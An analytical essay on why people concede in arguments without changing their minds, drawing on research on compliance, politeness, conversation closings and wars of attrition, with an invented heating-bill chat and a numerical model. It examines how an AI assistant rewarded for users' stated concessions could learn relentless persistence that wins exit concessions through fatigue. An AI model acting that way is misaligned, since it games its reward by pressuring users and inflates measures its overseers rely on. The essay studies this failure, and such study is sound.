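# Concessions made out of politeness, fatigue or the wish to end a conversation

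## What a concession can mean

A concession is a statement in conversation that grants all or part of the other side's point. People often concede because an argument has changed their minds. They also concede to be polite, because they are tired, or because they want to stop talking, and then they say they agree without changing what they believe. The difference matters wherever someone counts stated agreement as success. It has become a practical problem for developers of AI systems, who can train and test an assistant on whether it persuades users, because the easiest sign that a user has been persuaded is that the user says so.

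In an invented case, an AI assistant tells a user that switching the heating off overnight uses less gas than leaving it on low. The user objects that the boiler will have to work twice as hard at dawn. The assistant replies that a warm house loses heat faster than a cool one, so a house that cools overnight loses less in total. The user brings up the thick stone walls, then a brother-in-law who fits boilers, then last January's bill, which went up in the month the user tried switching the heating off. The assistant answers each point, the last by saying that January was unusually cold. After six exchanges, the user types, "fair point, I guess you're right, anyway I have to go".

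A user who concedes may have changed their mind. Belief revision is a change in what a person believes or how confident they are, whether or not they say so. Someone whose confidence falls from 90% to 60% during a conversation has revised their belief considerably, but will probably still act on it.

The agreement may instead cover less than it seems to. "Fair point" most naturally refers to the assistant's latest message, about January. A person can accept that cold weather explains the bill and still think stone walls are a special case. "I guess you're right" sounds broader, but it may also refer only to the point about the weather.

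A person may also concede out of courtesy, to spare someone embarrassment or friction, without having changed their mind. This protects what politeness researchers call face, the public self-image that people look after for themselves and each other in conversation. People may do the same with software out of habit, though it isn't obvious that they owe it this courtesy.

Finally, a user may make an exit concession, which means conceding to end the conversation, again without changing their mind. They may be tired of typing one sentence and getting three paragraphs back, or they may need to go because dinner is ready. The assistant's persistence can cause the fatigue, but not the need to go.

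More than one of these readings can be true at once, and the eleven-word message fits all of them. Telling them apart would take evidence from outside the transcript, such as whether the user switches the heating off that night or what the user tells the brother-in-law at the weekend.

### Compliance and private acceptance

By the early 1950s, social psychologists distinguished compliance, which means going along outwardly, from private acceptance, which means coming to agree inwardly. Kelman (1961), in *Processes of Opinion Change*, traces the distinction to several writers of the previous decade, among them Leon Festinger, whose chapter "An Analysis of Compliant Behavior" appeared in 1953. Kelman's own doctoral experiment, published the same year, showed outward agreement and inward change moving in opposite directions.

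*Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (Kelman, 1953) describes an experiment with 246 pupils in nine seventh-grade classes in New Haven, Connecticut. The pupils first rated a dozen comic-book stories as reading for younger children. Half were jungle stories like Tarzan, and half were "fantastic hero" stories like Superman, which most children preferred. A day or two later, a visiting speaker argued for the jungle stories and against the hero stories, and the pupils wrote short essays on their own views. Three classes had no incentive to agree with the speaker. In three others, the experimenters promised a reward for agreeing but said that only a few pupils would get it. In the remaining three, they promised the reward to everyone who agreed.

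The pupils rated a second set of stories a week after the first. Kelman took care to keep this session separate from the talk. It was run by a woman, whereas the speakers had been men. The class teacher, who had been absent before, was present, and nobody mentioned the talk or the essays.

*Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) summarised the results half a century later. The assured reward produced the most essays on the speaker's side, but the uncertain reward produced the most change in the ratings, even among pupils whose essays had gone against the speaker. Anyone judging the three methods by the essays alone would have picked the wrong one as the most persuasive.

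The experiment, which used comic books and prizes, differs from a tired adult's argument about a boiler, and it did not vary fatigue or the length of the talk. Kelman's explanation applies to such an argument better than the experiment's numbers do. He proposed that whether agreement lasts depends on what people silently tell themselves while they voice it. The agreement tends to survive into other settings if they supply themselves with reasons for it, but tends not to if they are thinking of objections or are merely irritated. He expected objections or irritation when people dislike the communicator, when the pressure frustrates their own needs, or when the atmosphere is high-pressure. A user who types "you're right" while thinking that the conversation will never end fits that description rather well.

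Kelman later decided that two categories were too few. Accounts of religious conversion and of "thought reform" in Chinese prisons had convinced him that people can sincerely adopt a belief that still depends on a relationship and stays isolated from their other values. He called this identification. He kept the word compliance for accepting influence to get a favourable reaction or avoid an unfavourable one, and used internalization for adopting a view because it fits one's own values.

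The scheme is useful here because it came with a test. In a 1958 experiment that Kelman recounts, Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over rewards, one as attractive, one as credible, and one as none of these. Every student then completed three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker in mind but no surveillance, and one with neither. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change in opinion only under surveillance, while those who had heard the credible speaker showed it under all three conditions.

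A workable way to tell compliance from acceptance is to ask again where the persuader cannot see the answer. A private rating here means a person's own report of their view, given outside the conversation and unseen by the party that was trying to change it. By contrast, the user types the closing line of a chat directly to the persuader.

One objection to applying this to AI is that people should need exit concessions less with software than with one another. Kelman's powerful speaker could supply or withhold something the students wanted, whereas a chat assistant has very little to withhold, and the user can close the window at any moment without a word. The objection may well be right, but it concerns how often such concessions occur, which only observation can settle.

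Saying something can also lead a person to believe it. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) begins with two studies by Janis and King in which people's private opinions shifted towards positions the experimenters had made them voice. A user who concedes a point without believing it could therefore come to partly believe it by the following week. Private ratings taken straight after the conversation and a week later may differ, and neither is simply the right one.

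### Granting a point without asserting it

Psychologists tend to treat agreement without belief as a sign of pressure, but philosophers of argument have a more innocent explanation for some cases. *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, describes an argument as a kind of game in which each speaker builds up a public stock of commitments, and different moves create commitments of different strength. Krabbe's *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999) restates and extends the account.

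Someone who asserts a statement takes on a burden of proof and must defend it if the other side asks. Someone who merely concedes it has no such burden and only agrees to let the other side use it as a premise. Suppose that in the second turn the assistant had asked, "Would you accept that a warm house loses heat faster than a cool one?" and the user had answered "sure". The assistant could then use that answer as a premise, but it could not fairly demand that the user prove it. Krabbe classes such a demand as a subtle straw man, since it treats the user as having asserted something the user only conceded. This scheme also counts every assertion as a concession, though many concessions carry no burden of proof.

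Concessions also differ in how easily a speaker can take them back. A speaker can withdraw what Krabbe calls a free concession without explanation, at least in a relaxed discussion. Withdrawing a presumption, such as the general reliability of a source that both sides normally trust, requires a reason. A principle, a deep conviction that the other side has drawn out, is the hardest to withdraw, and under the rules the speaker may have to keep it until the discussion ends. "Fair point" looks like a free concession. In a longer conversation, the user might have taken it back two messages later, but here the user left, so the record ends with the concession.

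Under the rules of the game, a participant who has conceded every premise of an argument, including the unstated ones, must concede the conclusion or withdraw a premise. A user who accepted the premises only for the sake of argument can therefore have to agree for consistency's sake, even though they never believed the premises. Withdrawing one would reopen the argument, so for a user who is about to leave, it is easier to say "I guess you're right".

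Such a concession leaves out what the theory calls "dark-side" commitments, which others can only infer from a person's background and behaviour and which may be hidden even from the person who has them. Commitments that a speaker takes on openly, by speaking, are "light-side". In Krabbe's model, a dispute ends when one party gives up the thesis or the other gives up the doubt, and this counts as a change in light-side commitments. That is reasonable for a theory of how discussions ought to run, but the model was never meant to measure belief and includes no estimate of how often the two kinds of commitment differ. It does follow from the model that a person can concede something they don't believe without being insincere, so even a perfectly frank and rested user would leave some gap between words and beliefs.

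### Scores and rewards

A belief-revision score is any measure of whether a conversation changed a person's mind. Careful versions do not rely on the conversation's wording. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recorded each participant's belief before and after they saw an AI system's answer, and sorted the changes into types. A "flip" means that someone switched to the AI's side. "Reinforcement" means that someone who already agreed with the AI became more convinced, and "weakening" means that someone who still disagreed became less sure of their own view. The user who went from nine-tenths to six-tenths sure about the heating would count as a weakening, but a transcript ending in "you're right" would not show that.

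A developer could have good reasons to train an assistant on a score that counts how often users revise their views. Users have mistaken ideas about medicines, tax rules and boilers, and an assistant that learns only from their approval has an incentive to leave those ideas alone. Rewarding it for revisions gives it a reason to correct them. Argumentation theory also lends some support, since Krabbe observes that someone who never retracts anything, even under cogent arguments, hardly qualifies as a reasonable discussant. But the plan needs an independent check on who is right, because the score rewards the assistant just as much for talking a user out of a true belief.

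To turn a score into training, developers need a reward. An outcome-based reward is a training signal that depends only on how a conversation ends, not on how it got there. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) comes close to this. Its reward for a whole conversation is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 0.01\,C_{\text{effort}},$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is a task evaluator's score between 0 and 1, and $C_{\text{effort}}$, also between 0 and 1, rises with the number of user turns and the amount of text on both sides. Training computes both terms once, for the complete conversation, and gives no separate credit for good intermediate steps. The effort term means that the route counts for something, but not for much. Suppose a developer replaced the task score with a belief-revision score that gave 1 for a closing concession and 0 otherwise. The heating conversation would then earn at least 0.99, even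 if it had used up every turn and every word the budget allowed.

An AI system can be rewarded for changes in belief during an interaction when the beliefs are its own. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) trains an agent to identify a correct concept by asking questions. Besides a reward at the end, the agent receives a bonus at each turn in proportion to $\max(\Delta\text{Belief}, 0)$, the rise in its belief in the correct answer. Researchers can calculate this rise because they have access to the model and know the answer, but they have no such access to a user's beliefs.

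A user's words are easy to collect and classify, because the transcript already exists and another model can label its last message in a moment. By contrast, to learn what children thought of comic books in 1953, Kelman needed ratings from before and after a talk, a week apart, with different adults in the room and a rule against discussing the talk. Few users of a commercial product would sit through the equivalent, so it is tempting to treat "I guess you're right" as a substitute for the second questionnaire.

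Whether it is reasonable to count concessions as changed minds depends on two facts. The first is the share of concessions that are empty, meaning the user's view didn't change. (Some users also change their minds without saying so, so the score can undercount too.) The second, which matters more, is whether pressure and longer conversations increase that share. If one concession in five were empty whatever the assistant did, the score would be too high, but an assistant that got more concessions would still be changing more minds. Now suppose, with made-up figures, that a brief and courteous assistant gets 40 concessions in 100 conversations, of which 4 are empty, while a relentless one gets 60, of which 30 are empty. The first has changed 36 minds and the second 30, but the second gets the higher score, and training on that score would make the next assistant even more relentless.

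## How politeness and the closing of conversations produce agreement

Two lines of research on ordinary talk help explain why people make empty concessions, as they did long before anyone trained software to win them. Politeness theory deals with what a speaker risks by contradicting someone. Conversation analysis uses recordings and detailed transcripts of natural talk to study how speakers order and time what they say, including how they end a conversation. Both give reasons to expect people to agree without changing their minds, although people in an open quarrel do not concede very often.

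### What a contradiction costs

The standard account of politeness began as a long essay, *Universals in language usage* (1978), in which Brown and Levinson tried to explain why speakers of three unrelated languages (English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico) phrase polite remarks in such similar ways. They reissued the essay as a book, *Politeness* (1987), with a survey of the research it had prompted.

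Their explanation starts from face, an idea they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman and divided in two. Positive face is the wish for other people to like and approve of oneself and one's opinions, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Acts that by their nature go against either wish are called face-threatening acts. Wilamová (2005), in *On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse*, gives refusal, disagreement and criticism as examples. If the user in the heating conversation tells the assistant that it is wrong, the user threatens its positive face. The assistant's sixth long reply threatens the user's negative face because it takes up more of the user's evening.

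The theory weighs a threat by adding up three things:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

Here $x$ is the act, $S$ the speaker and $H$ the hearer. $D$ is the social distance between them, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R_x$ is how serious an imposition their culture considers the act. As the weight rises, speakers move from saying it bluntly, to softening it with friendliness, then with deference or apology, to hinting, and finally to not saying it at all.

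Suppose each term runs from 1 to 5. When the user first objects about the boiler, distance might be 3, since the two are strangers, and power and seriousness might each be 1, for a total of 5. By the sixth exchange, the assistant has answered every objection patiently and sounds like a heating engineer. It can't make the user do anything, but expertise gives a speaker some power over whose account is accepted, so power might now be 3. Saying "no, still wrong" would now dismiss a lot of careful work, so seriousness might be 4. Even if familiarity has reduced distance to 2, the total is 9, and a user who was blunt at the start has reason to be vague by the end. The whole increase comes from the assistant's manner and persistence, and could happen even if its arguments were bad.

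The numbers are invented, and different ones could leave the total unchanged. The formula also assumes that the hearer has face to lose. A user who regards the assistant as a machine without feelings can contradict it without worrying about its face, whatever the three terms add up to.

Brown and Levinson's friendly ways of softening a threat include two that bear directly on concessions. Speakers can seek agreement by steering towards safe topics or repeating part of what the other person has said. They can also avoid disagreement through token agreement, hedged opinions and white lies. *The concept of face and politeness* (2013) reproduces an example in which somebody, asked whether a woman is small, begins with "yes, yes", then says "smallish" and ends with "not really small but certainly not very big". The answer is closer to no, but a listener who heard only the first two words would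 take it as a yes. A speaker who tells a white lie doesn't add such a correction, and most polite concessions are mild white lies.

Geoffrey Leech's *Principles of Pragmatics* (1983) states the same tendency as a rule, the agreement maxim, under which speakers should minimise disagreement between themselves and others and maximise agreement. In practice, people exaggerate their agreement and prefer partial disagreement to complete disagreement. If someone who thinks the assistant is right about January and wrong about stone walls follows the maxim, they will mention January. They may also do so for tactical reasons. ICAR's *Concession*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, describes giving up a sub-point as possibly "an orderly retreat", made in the hope that the opponent will concede another point in return.

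### When the "but" comes late

Anita Pomerantz's *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments* (1984) examined what people say in recorded talk just after someone offers an opinion. Speakers who agreed usually did so immediately and directly. Before disagreeing, speakers paused, said "well", asked the other person to repeat the remark, or began with a weak agreement followed by "but". The pause gives the first speaker a chance to soften the opinion before anyone openly disagrees.

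Conversation analysts call the prompt pattern preferred and the delayed one dispreferred. The terms describe how a response is delivered, not what the speaker wants, so a quick "yes" doesn't prove enthusiasm. Pomerantz also found an exception when people criticise themselves. Listeners then delay agreement, because agreeing promptly would be an insult. An assistant that apologises for explaining something badly therefore invites the user to reply that it makes perfect sense, which a careless scorer could mistake for a change of mind.

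Weak agreement in a transcript is hard to interpret because "fair point" often comes before a disagreement. In the heating conversation, the user typed "fair point" and left. They may have had nothing more to say, or they may have gone to dinner before typing an objection.

### People who are already quarrelling

Most of that applies to people who are not yet openly disagreeing. Kotthoff (1993), in *Disagreement and concession in disputes*, studied German and Anglo-American disputes and found that the pattern can reverse once disagreement is in the open. Each side then expects the other to defend its position, and speakers show reluctance when they concede rather than when they disagree. Kotthoff uses "concession" only for agreement on the central issue by someone who had earlier disagreed, not for partial agreement that introduces a new objection. Speakers moved towards a concession in steps,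 and those who changed position without leading up to it could seem unable to defend an opinion.

Conceding can also threaten a person's face, which is a real difficulty for the idea that people concede out of courtesy. By the sixth exchange about the heating, the dispute is well under way, and the user would lose some face by giving in. Brown and Levinson allowed for this, since they also recognised acts that damage the speaker's own standing, such as contradicting oneself. But if disagreeing and conceding both threaten face, the theory can't predict what a tired person will do unless the two threats can be compared, and nobody has a way to measure either. For a family argument, my guess is no better than anyone's. In a private chat, conceding is probably the smaller threat, because there is no audience and the opponent may not remember the exchange tomorrow.

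The closing message in the heating conversation has the form Kotthoff describes. It grants one point, hedges with "I guess", and then grants the whole argument. The writer would use the same wording whether they were really reluctant to give up their position or reluctant to pretend they agreed.

Samuel Vuchinich spent years studying how quarrels end. *Family Members as Third Parties in Dyadic Family Conflict* (Vuchinich, Emery and Cassidy, 1988) is based on 176 disputes among 52 American families, who were filmed at dinner with no researcher in the house. An exchange counted as a dispute if it included at least two consecutive acts of opposition, and the dispute was over once three turns (here, one person's stretch of talk) had passed without any.

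| Ending | What happened | Share of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Standoff | The family dropped the matter unresolved | 64.5% |
| Submission | One person gave in to the other | 22.1% |
| Compromise | Each side gave way a little | 9.3% |
| Withdrawal | One person refused to go on talking or left the room | 4.1% |

When no third person joined in, the case closest to a chat with an assistant, submission rose to 27.6% and withdrawal fell to 1.0%. Even then, most quarrels ended without anyone giving in. Dersley and Wootton (2001), in *In the heat of the sequence*, describe the same pattern in Vuchinich's 1990 chapter on dinner-table disputes, where both sides usually still disagreed at the end, and in Marjorie Goodwin's work on children's arguments in the street.

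These quarrels averaged only 3.7 turns when nobody else intervened, so they provide little evidence about fatigue. Vuchinich's *Starting and stopping spontaneous family conflicts* found that the probability of another hostile move stayed constant as a dispute went on. The families were volunteers, many of the people arguing were children, and one family could supply several disputes. Giving in was also hard to recognise, as pairs of coders agreed on 71% of the moves to give in or offer a compromise, compared with 93% of the moves that continued the conflict.

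People at a dinner table also have ways to leave an argument. In the example Vuchinich and colleagues use to illustrate their coding, a father tells two children to "button it", and after 2.3 seconds of silence the mother asks him whether Mr Baxter showed him that big tomato. *Analysis on the linguistic features of conflict discourse* describes Chinese students who also escaped stalemates over mathematics problems by changing the subject, which saved face for both sides. Students interviewed for *When Politics Gets Personal* described shrugging or rolling their eyes when a political argument had become futile. Shrugging doesn't help a user who is typing to an assistant. The user can change the subject, but an assistant trained to change minds may keep returning to the argument, which would rule out the most common way for dinner-table arguments to end.

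### Getting to goodbye

Leaving a conversation takes some work. In *Opening up Closings*, Schegloff and Sacks (1973) start from the observation that whenever one speaker finishes, another may begin, so ordinary turn-taking never ends a conversation. Going quiet doesn't solve this, because the other person notices the silence and takes it for anger or brusqueness. The usual solution is a pair of goodbyes. The first speaker proposes stopping, and the second shows that they have understood and are willing.

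Speakers can't say the first goodbye anywhere, however. They first need to establish that neither of them has anything more to raise, and they often do this with what Schegloff and Sacks call a possible pre-closing, a "well", "OK" or "so" that falls in pitch and makes up the whole turn. It neither adds to the topic nor starts a new one, which leaves the other person free to bring up something they have been saving. If they pass too, with an "OK" of their own, the closing has begun. Otherwise the talk may go on for a long time. In one 85-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing came on page 20.

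The agreement comes just before an "OK" of this kind, which works only at the end of a topic, because the speakers have to end the topic together. They may exchange an "okay?" and an "alright", or one of them may offer a piece of conventional wisdom as the moral of the story, which the other can hardly dispute. In one transcript, Theresa remarks that things always work out for the best, Dorrinne replies "oh certainly", and they say goodnight a few words later. Dorrinne's reply is poor evidence that she believes things always work out for the best.

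An objection, by contrast, keeps the topic open and calls for a reply. This matters most in conversations that people expect from the start to have a single topic, because the end of that topic is the occasion to end the conversation. A question to an assistant about a heating bill is a clear example. The topic stays open as long as the user objects, and granting the point ends both the topic and any reason to keep talking.

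In the best illustration from Schegloff and Sacks, which involves no dispute, Jack calls to invite Judy out, but she is already going to dinner elsewhere. He tells her to get her clothes on and collect some of that free food, she says "okay then Jack", and they say goodbye. Grammatically, she has consented to an order, but on their analysis she has accepted his proposal to end the call, and she would not be inconsistent if she then failed to get dressed. "I guess you're right" can work in the same way, as agreement that the conversation is over.

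The argument has limits, because a speaker can leave without finishing the topic. "I have to go" can interrupt even in the middle of a sentence, and unlike "OK" it does not invite the other person to add anything. The user in the heating conversation could have left out the concession and seemed only slightly less polite. Closing is also hardly a problem in a chat window, where people don't take silence for anger.

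People also escape from persistent talkers without conceding. In *Conversations, and how we end them* (2021), a comment in *Nature*, the conversation analyst Elizabeth Stokoe describes a salesperson who rings a company to sell printing systems. The client says that the company is happy with its present supplier. The salesperson asks when the contract is up for review, and the client repeats that they are happy. When the salesperson asks again, the client says "Okay. Thank you" and hangs up. The "okay" doesn't answer the question or concede anything, but a program that sorted conversations by the wording of their last line might well record it as agreement.

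### Whether people are waiting to leave

An exit concession can happen only when someone wants to leave a conversation but is still in it. *Do Conversations End When People Want Them To?* (Mastroianni et al., 2021) examines how common this is through two studies, using participants' reports on 932 conversations. In one, 806 people answered an online survey about their most recent in-person conversation, usually with someone they knew well. In the other, pairs of strangers talked in a laboratory about whatever they liked for up to 45 minutes, then answered the same questions about when they had wanted to stop.

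The finding that made headlines was that only about 2% of conversations ended when both people wanted them to. That figure comes from the laboratory study, because the survey covered only one person in each conversation. The laboratory study had 126 pairs, so 2% is two or three conversations.

The Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* reports the other, more informative laboratory results. In about 46% of the conversations, both people had wanted to stop sooner. In 10%, both had wanted to continue, although one of them had ended it. Almost 69% of participants remembered feeling ready to finish at some point. Yet the average participant wanted to talk for nearly a minute longer, because the people who wanted more time more than offset those who wanted less. In the survey, the average participant wanted almost two extra minutes.

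The study suggests that people hide the wish to leave a conversation rather well, though it does not support the idea that everyone wants to leave. Participants' estimates of how long their partner wanted to talk were off by about 64%, even though they had been sitting in the same room. A persuader who could see only typed words would be less likely to notice. The researchers neither asked anyone to change a partner's mind nor counted concessions, so the results concern the wish to leave, not what people say in order to leave.

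Stokoe's comment raises several objections. The survey depended on memory. The laboratory study left out 57 of its 183 pairs, who talked for the full 45 minutes without ending their conversation. Some of them may have been enjoying themselves, and others may have been the people who find it hardest to leave. The participants were also talking because a study required it, so they had a different stake in the ending than people in everyday conversation. Without transcripts, nobody can tell what was happening when someone wanted to stop.

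She also doubts that a preferred finishing time is always the right thing to measure. The client in the sales call presumably never wanted the call. In another recording, a father tells his daughter, who lives in residential care, that he is going to get on now. He says it again 45 seconds later, and they go through three more rounds, including "I love you", before they hang up. Comparing wanted and actual minutes would make this look like a failure of coordination, when he was staying on the line to show that he cared.

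Schroeder (2021), in *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor*, counts individuals instead of pairs, includes the people whom the researchers later excluded, and finds that 15.6% had a conversation that ended when they wanted. She asks what it means to want a conversation to end, since a moment of boredom can quickly turn into interest. An article from The Conversation (2021) went further and called the 2% figure a cause for celebration, because the other 98% of conversations show people cooperating until they can part without offending each other. That may be the fairer description of the speakers, but polite concessions are part of the same cooperation, so their words may not report what they believe.

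### Other cultures, and what transcripts leave out

Nearly all of these recordings are of English or German speakers, and critics have long disputed that the principles of face theory are universal. Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that the concept of negative face fits Japanese poorly, because Japanese speakers attend more to their place in relation to others than to a private territory. Even saying in Japanese that today is Saturday requires choosing a verb form that marks the relationship, though the remark threatens nobody's face. Yueguo Gu argued in 1990 that in Chinese, pressing an invitation on someone is ordinarily polite and not an imposition. Where people expect to refuse an offer several times before giving way, their eventual acceptance reveals little about what they originally wanted.

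Deborah Schiffrin's *Jewish Argument as Sociability* (1984) challenged the assumption that disagreement is a threat. The speakers she studied in Philadelphia argued with each other as a way of being friendly, and among them a quick "fair point" might be colder than arguing back. Kotthoff, in *Lernersprachliche und Interkulturelle Ursachen für kommunikative Irritationen*, which includes talk between native and non-native speakers, treats stepwise concession as complex and face-threatening, and a learner who can't manage the steps may concede more abruptly than they meant to. Politeness can still cause empty concessions, but a single correction factor for them is implausible, because users in two countries could be equally unpersuaded in private and still make quite different numbers of concessions.

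Even within one culture, a transcript contains only what people said. Conversation analysts accept this limit because they study the order that speakers display to each other. Pomerantz could show that disagreement comes late without knowing how many of the prompt agreements were sincere. The coders in the dinner-table study recorded a submission when one person gave in, but could not tell whether that person had been persuaded or just wanted to get on with the meal. They would also have missed anyone in a standoff who had accepted the other person's argument but preferred not to admit it.

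Stokoe notes that a delayed or minimal reply often shows that someone wants a conversation to end. But a person who has just changed their mind may also want to leave because they have nothing left to argue about, so signs of wanting to leave aren't enough on their own to identify an empty concession.

She suggests giving people transcripts of their own conversations and asking them to mark where they had wanted to stop. Researchers could study concessions in a similar way, by showing someone their line "I guess you're right" when the persuader isn't present and asking what they had meant by it. People don't recall their own motives very reliably, but a private rating like Kelman's can't replace their recollections, since it wouldn't show whether the user had conceded out of kindness or fatigue.

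## A model of persistence and conversation length

Politeness and the difficulty of ending a conversation explain why people concede without changing their minds, but not why a persuader would learn to collect such concessions or why a score would rise when it did. A small model can show why both happen. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for real users.

### Three ways out of a conversation

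In each turn, a user who is still talking changes their mind and says so with probability $g$, makes an exit concession with probability $e$, or leaves without conceding with probability $q$. Otherwise, they go on to the next turn.

Each of the three outcomes ends the conversation and so prevents the other two. Medical statisticians call such outcomes competing risks, and *Competing risks and the clinical community* distinguishes two ways of describing them. A cause-specific hazard is the chance of one outcome at a given moment among people who have had none so far. Cumulative incidence is the share of the whole starting group that has had that outcome by a given time. Here $g$, $e$ and $q$ are hazards, while a belief-revision score that counts concessions is a cumulative incidence.

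Let $S_t$ be the share of users still talking when turn $t$ begins, so that $S_1 = 1$. Then

$$S_{t+1} = S_t\,(1 - g_t - e_t - q)$$

$$\text{stated concessions after } n \text{ turns} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} S_t\,(g_t + e_t), \qquad \text{true changes} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} S_t\,g_t$$

Suppose $g$ starts at 0.10 and halves every turn, because the assistant uses its best arguments first. Suppose also that $e$ is 0.02 times the turn number, because the user tires, and that $q$ stays at 0.05. Of 100 users, 10 change their minds in the first turn, 2 make exit concessions, 5 leave and 83 carry on. In the second turn $g$ is 0.05 and $e$ is 0.04, so about 4.2 of those 83 change their minds and 3.3 make exit concessions. The table gives running totals as percentages of the users who started, with small discrepancies from rounding.

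| After turn | True changes | Exit concessions | All stated concessions | Left without conceding | Still talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 83.0 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 5.3 | 19.5 | 9.2 | 71.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 9.6 | 25.5 | 12.7 | 61.7 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 31.2 | 15.8 | 52.9 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 19.8 | 36.9 | 18.5 | 44.7 |
| 6 | 17.2 | 25.2 | 42.4 | 20.7 | 36.9 |

Doubling the length from three turns to six raises the score by about 17 points and real change by about one point. The user in the heating conversation conceded in the sixth exchange. With these numbers, only about one in forty concessions at that stage would be sincere, compared with five in six in the first turn.

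### Why stopping never pays

Now suppose a developer trains the assistant with a reward of 1 for any stated concession and 0 for anything else. An assistant that drops the subject gets 0. If it tries one more turn, it has some chance of getting 1, and it loses nothing if the user refuses again or leaves. The value of being in turn $t$ is

$$V_t = \max\{\,0,\;\; g_t + e_t + (1 - g_t - e_t - q)\,V_{t+1}\,\}$$

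where the 0 is the value of stopping. The other term is larger whenever a concession is possible at all, so another turn is always worth taking.

The chance of a concession in any one turn falls from 12% to 8.5% by turn three as the good arguments run out, then rises to 12.3% by turn six as fatigue grows. Ten turns would bring the score to 60%, with true changes still at 17%. Training can produce this persistence without any plan to wear people down, because it strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a reward, and more than half of the concessions in the table come after turn two.

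If the developer could instead reward only true changes, and subtracted 0.01 for each turn of the user's time, the best policy would be to stop after turn four, because the chance of a true change in turn five is only 0.6%.

The size of the problem depends on the invented numbers. If fatigue never grew and $e$ stayed at 0.02, going from three turns to six would add five points to the score, of which a little over one would be real. So extra chances to concede inflate the score even when nobody is getting more tired. If good arguments never ran out and $g$ stayed at 0.10, with fatigue growing as before, the same three extra turns would add 24 points, 12 of them real, and persistence would do a fair amount of good.

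How quickly $g$ falls therefore matters, and evidence from people suggests that it does fall. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants to rate their belief after every message from an AI persuader. About half barely changed their ratings, and the rest shifted early and then drifted part of the way back. In the control condition of *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants' acceptance rose over the first few turns but did not differ significantly between the third and fourth, or the fourth and fifth. A pilot test in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) suggests otherwise. When one AI agent tried to influence another, the share of runs in which the target drifted past a set threshold kept rising as the turn limit increased from 8 to 64. However, the test used only one pair of models,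 and models don't have physical needs such as hunger.

The model also assumes that tired users concede. If they mostly close the window instead, fatigue raises $q$ and persistence earns much less, though still more than stopping.

### The war of attrition

Biologists and economists have long studied contests won by whoever lasts longest. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) considered two animals that display at each other without fighting until one gives way. The winner gets a prize worth $v$, and both animals lose more the longer the contest lasts. No fixed level of persistence is stable, because a rival can do better by holding out slightly longer or, if the level is very high, by giving up at once. The stable solution is to choose a limit at random, with density $\frac{1}{v}e^{-x/v}$, where $x$ is the loss from displaying up to that limit.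 On average, the two animals' combined losses then equal the value of the prize.

Maynard Smith assumed that persistence costs both sides the same. A conversation with an assistant costs the user an evening and costs the assistant hardly anything. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, a set of lecture notes, works through a version that allows unequal costs and gives each side a small chance of being a type that never quits. If the user is the weaker side, the probability that the user gives in at the very start is

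$$1 - z_U\, z_A^{-\lambda_A/\lambda_U}$$

where $z_U$ and $z_A$ are the chances that the user and the assistant never quit, and each $\lambda$ is that side's cost of delay divided by what it stands to win. Suppose both chances are 10%. With equal $\lambda$s, nobody gives in at the start. If the assistant's $\lambda$ is a tenth of the user's, 87% of users give in immediately, which is nearly everyone who would ever give in.

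This comparison exaggerates the user's difficulty. A user can leave without conceding anything and may not care about winning, whereas an animal that leaves loses the prize. Arguments also sometimes contain information about who is right, which the animals in Maynard Smith's model never get.

*A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017) models something closer to an actual argument. Two jurors, each with private evidence, take turns insisting on a verdict until one concedes, and every round is a burden to both. When their interests conflict sharply, the juror who concedes still thinks the verdict is wrong but "simply throws in the towel". When their biases are small, the juror who concedes has come to agree, though the vote is the same in both cases.

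Jurors in this model learn from each other's stubbornness. Holding out is a burden, so a juror who does it probably has strong evidence. Persistence is not evidence of this kind when an assistant can hold out without any burden, although a user accustomed to people may still take its sixth patient reply as a sign that it knows something. Jurors' insistence is also an imperfect guide to their beliefs. Near the end of a debate, patient jurors with small biases may argue against the verdict they privately favour, because holding out lets them learn more from the other juror's response.

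### Length as a confounder

Suppose a developer finds that an assistant gets more concessions after an update that also made its conversations longer. The longer conversations gave users more chances to concede and more time to get tired. They also contained more arguments, some of which may have been good. Users who were easily persuaded or easily bored had already left before the later turns, so those who remained were not a random sample of those who started.

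No number of transcripts can separate $g$ from $e$, because transcripts show only their sum. Suppose every concession in the table were sincere, so that $g$ was 0.12 in the first turn, 0.09 in the second, and so on, and $e$ was always zero. The transcripts would contain the same number of concessions at every turn, but true changes after six turns would be 42% instead of 17%.

Sorting conversations by length creates a further problem, because a conversation's length depends partly on what happens in it. In the model, allowing six turns instead of three raises the score by 17 points, but sorting by length hides this effect. Of the conversations that end in the first turn, 71% end with a concession, and the share is the same for those that the user ends in the sixth, so length appears to make no difference. If the assistant has to stop after six turns and an analyst includes the conversations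 that reached the limit, the sixth-turn figure falls to 12%, and long conversations look like failures.

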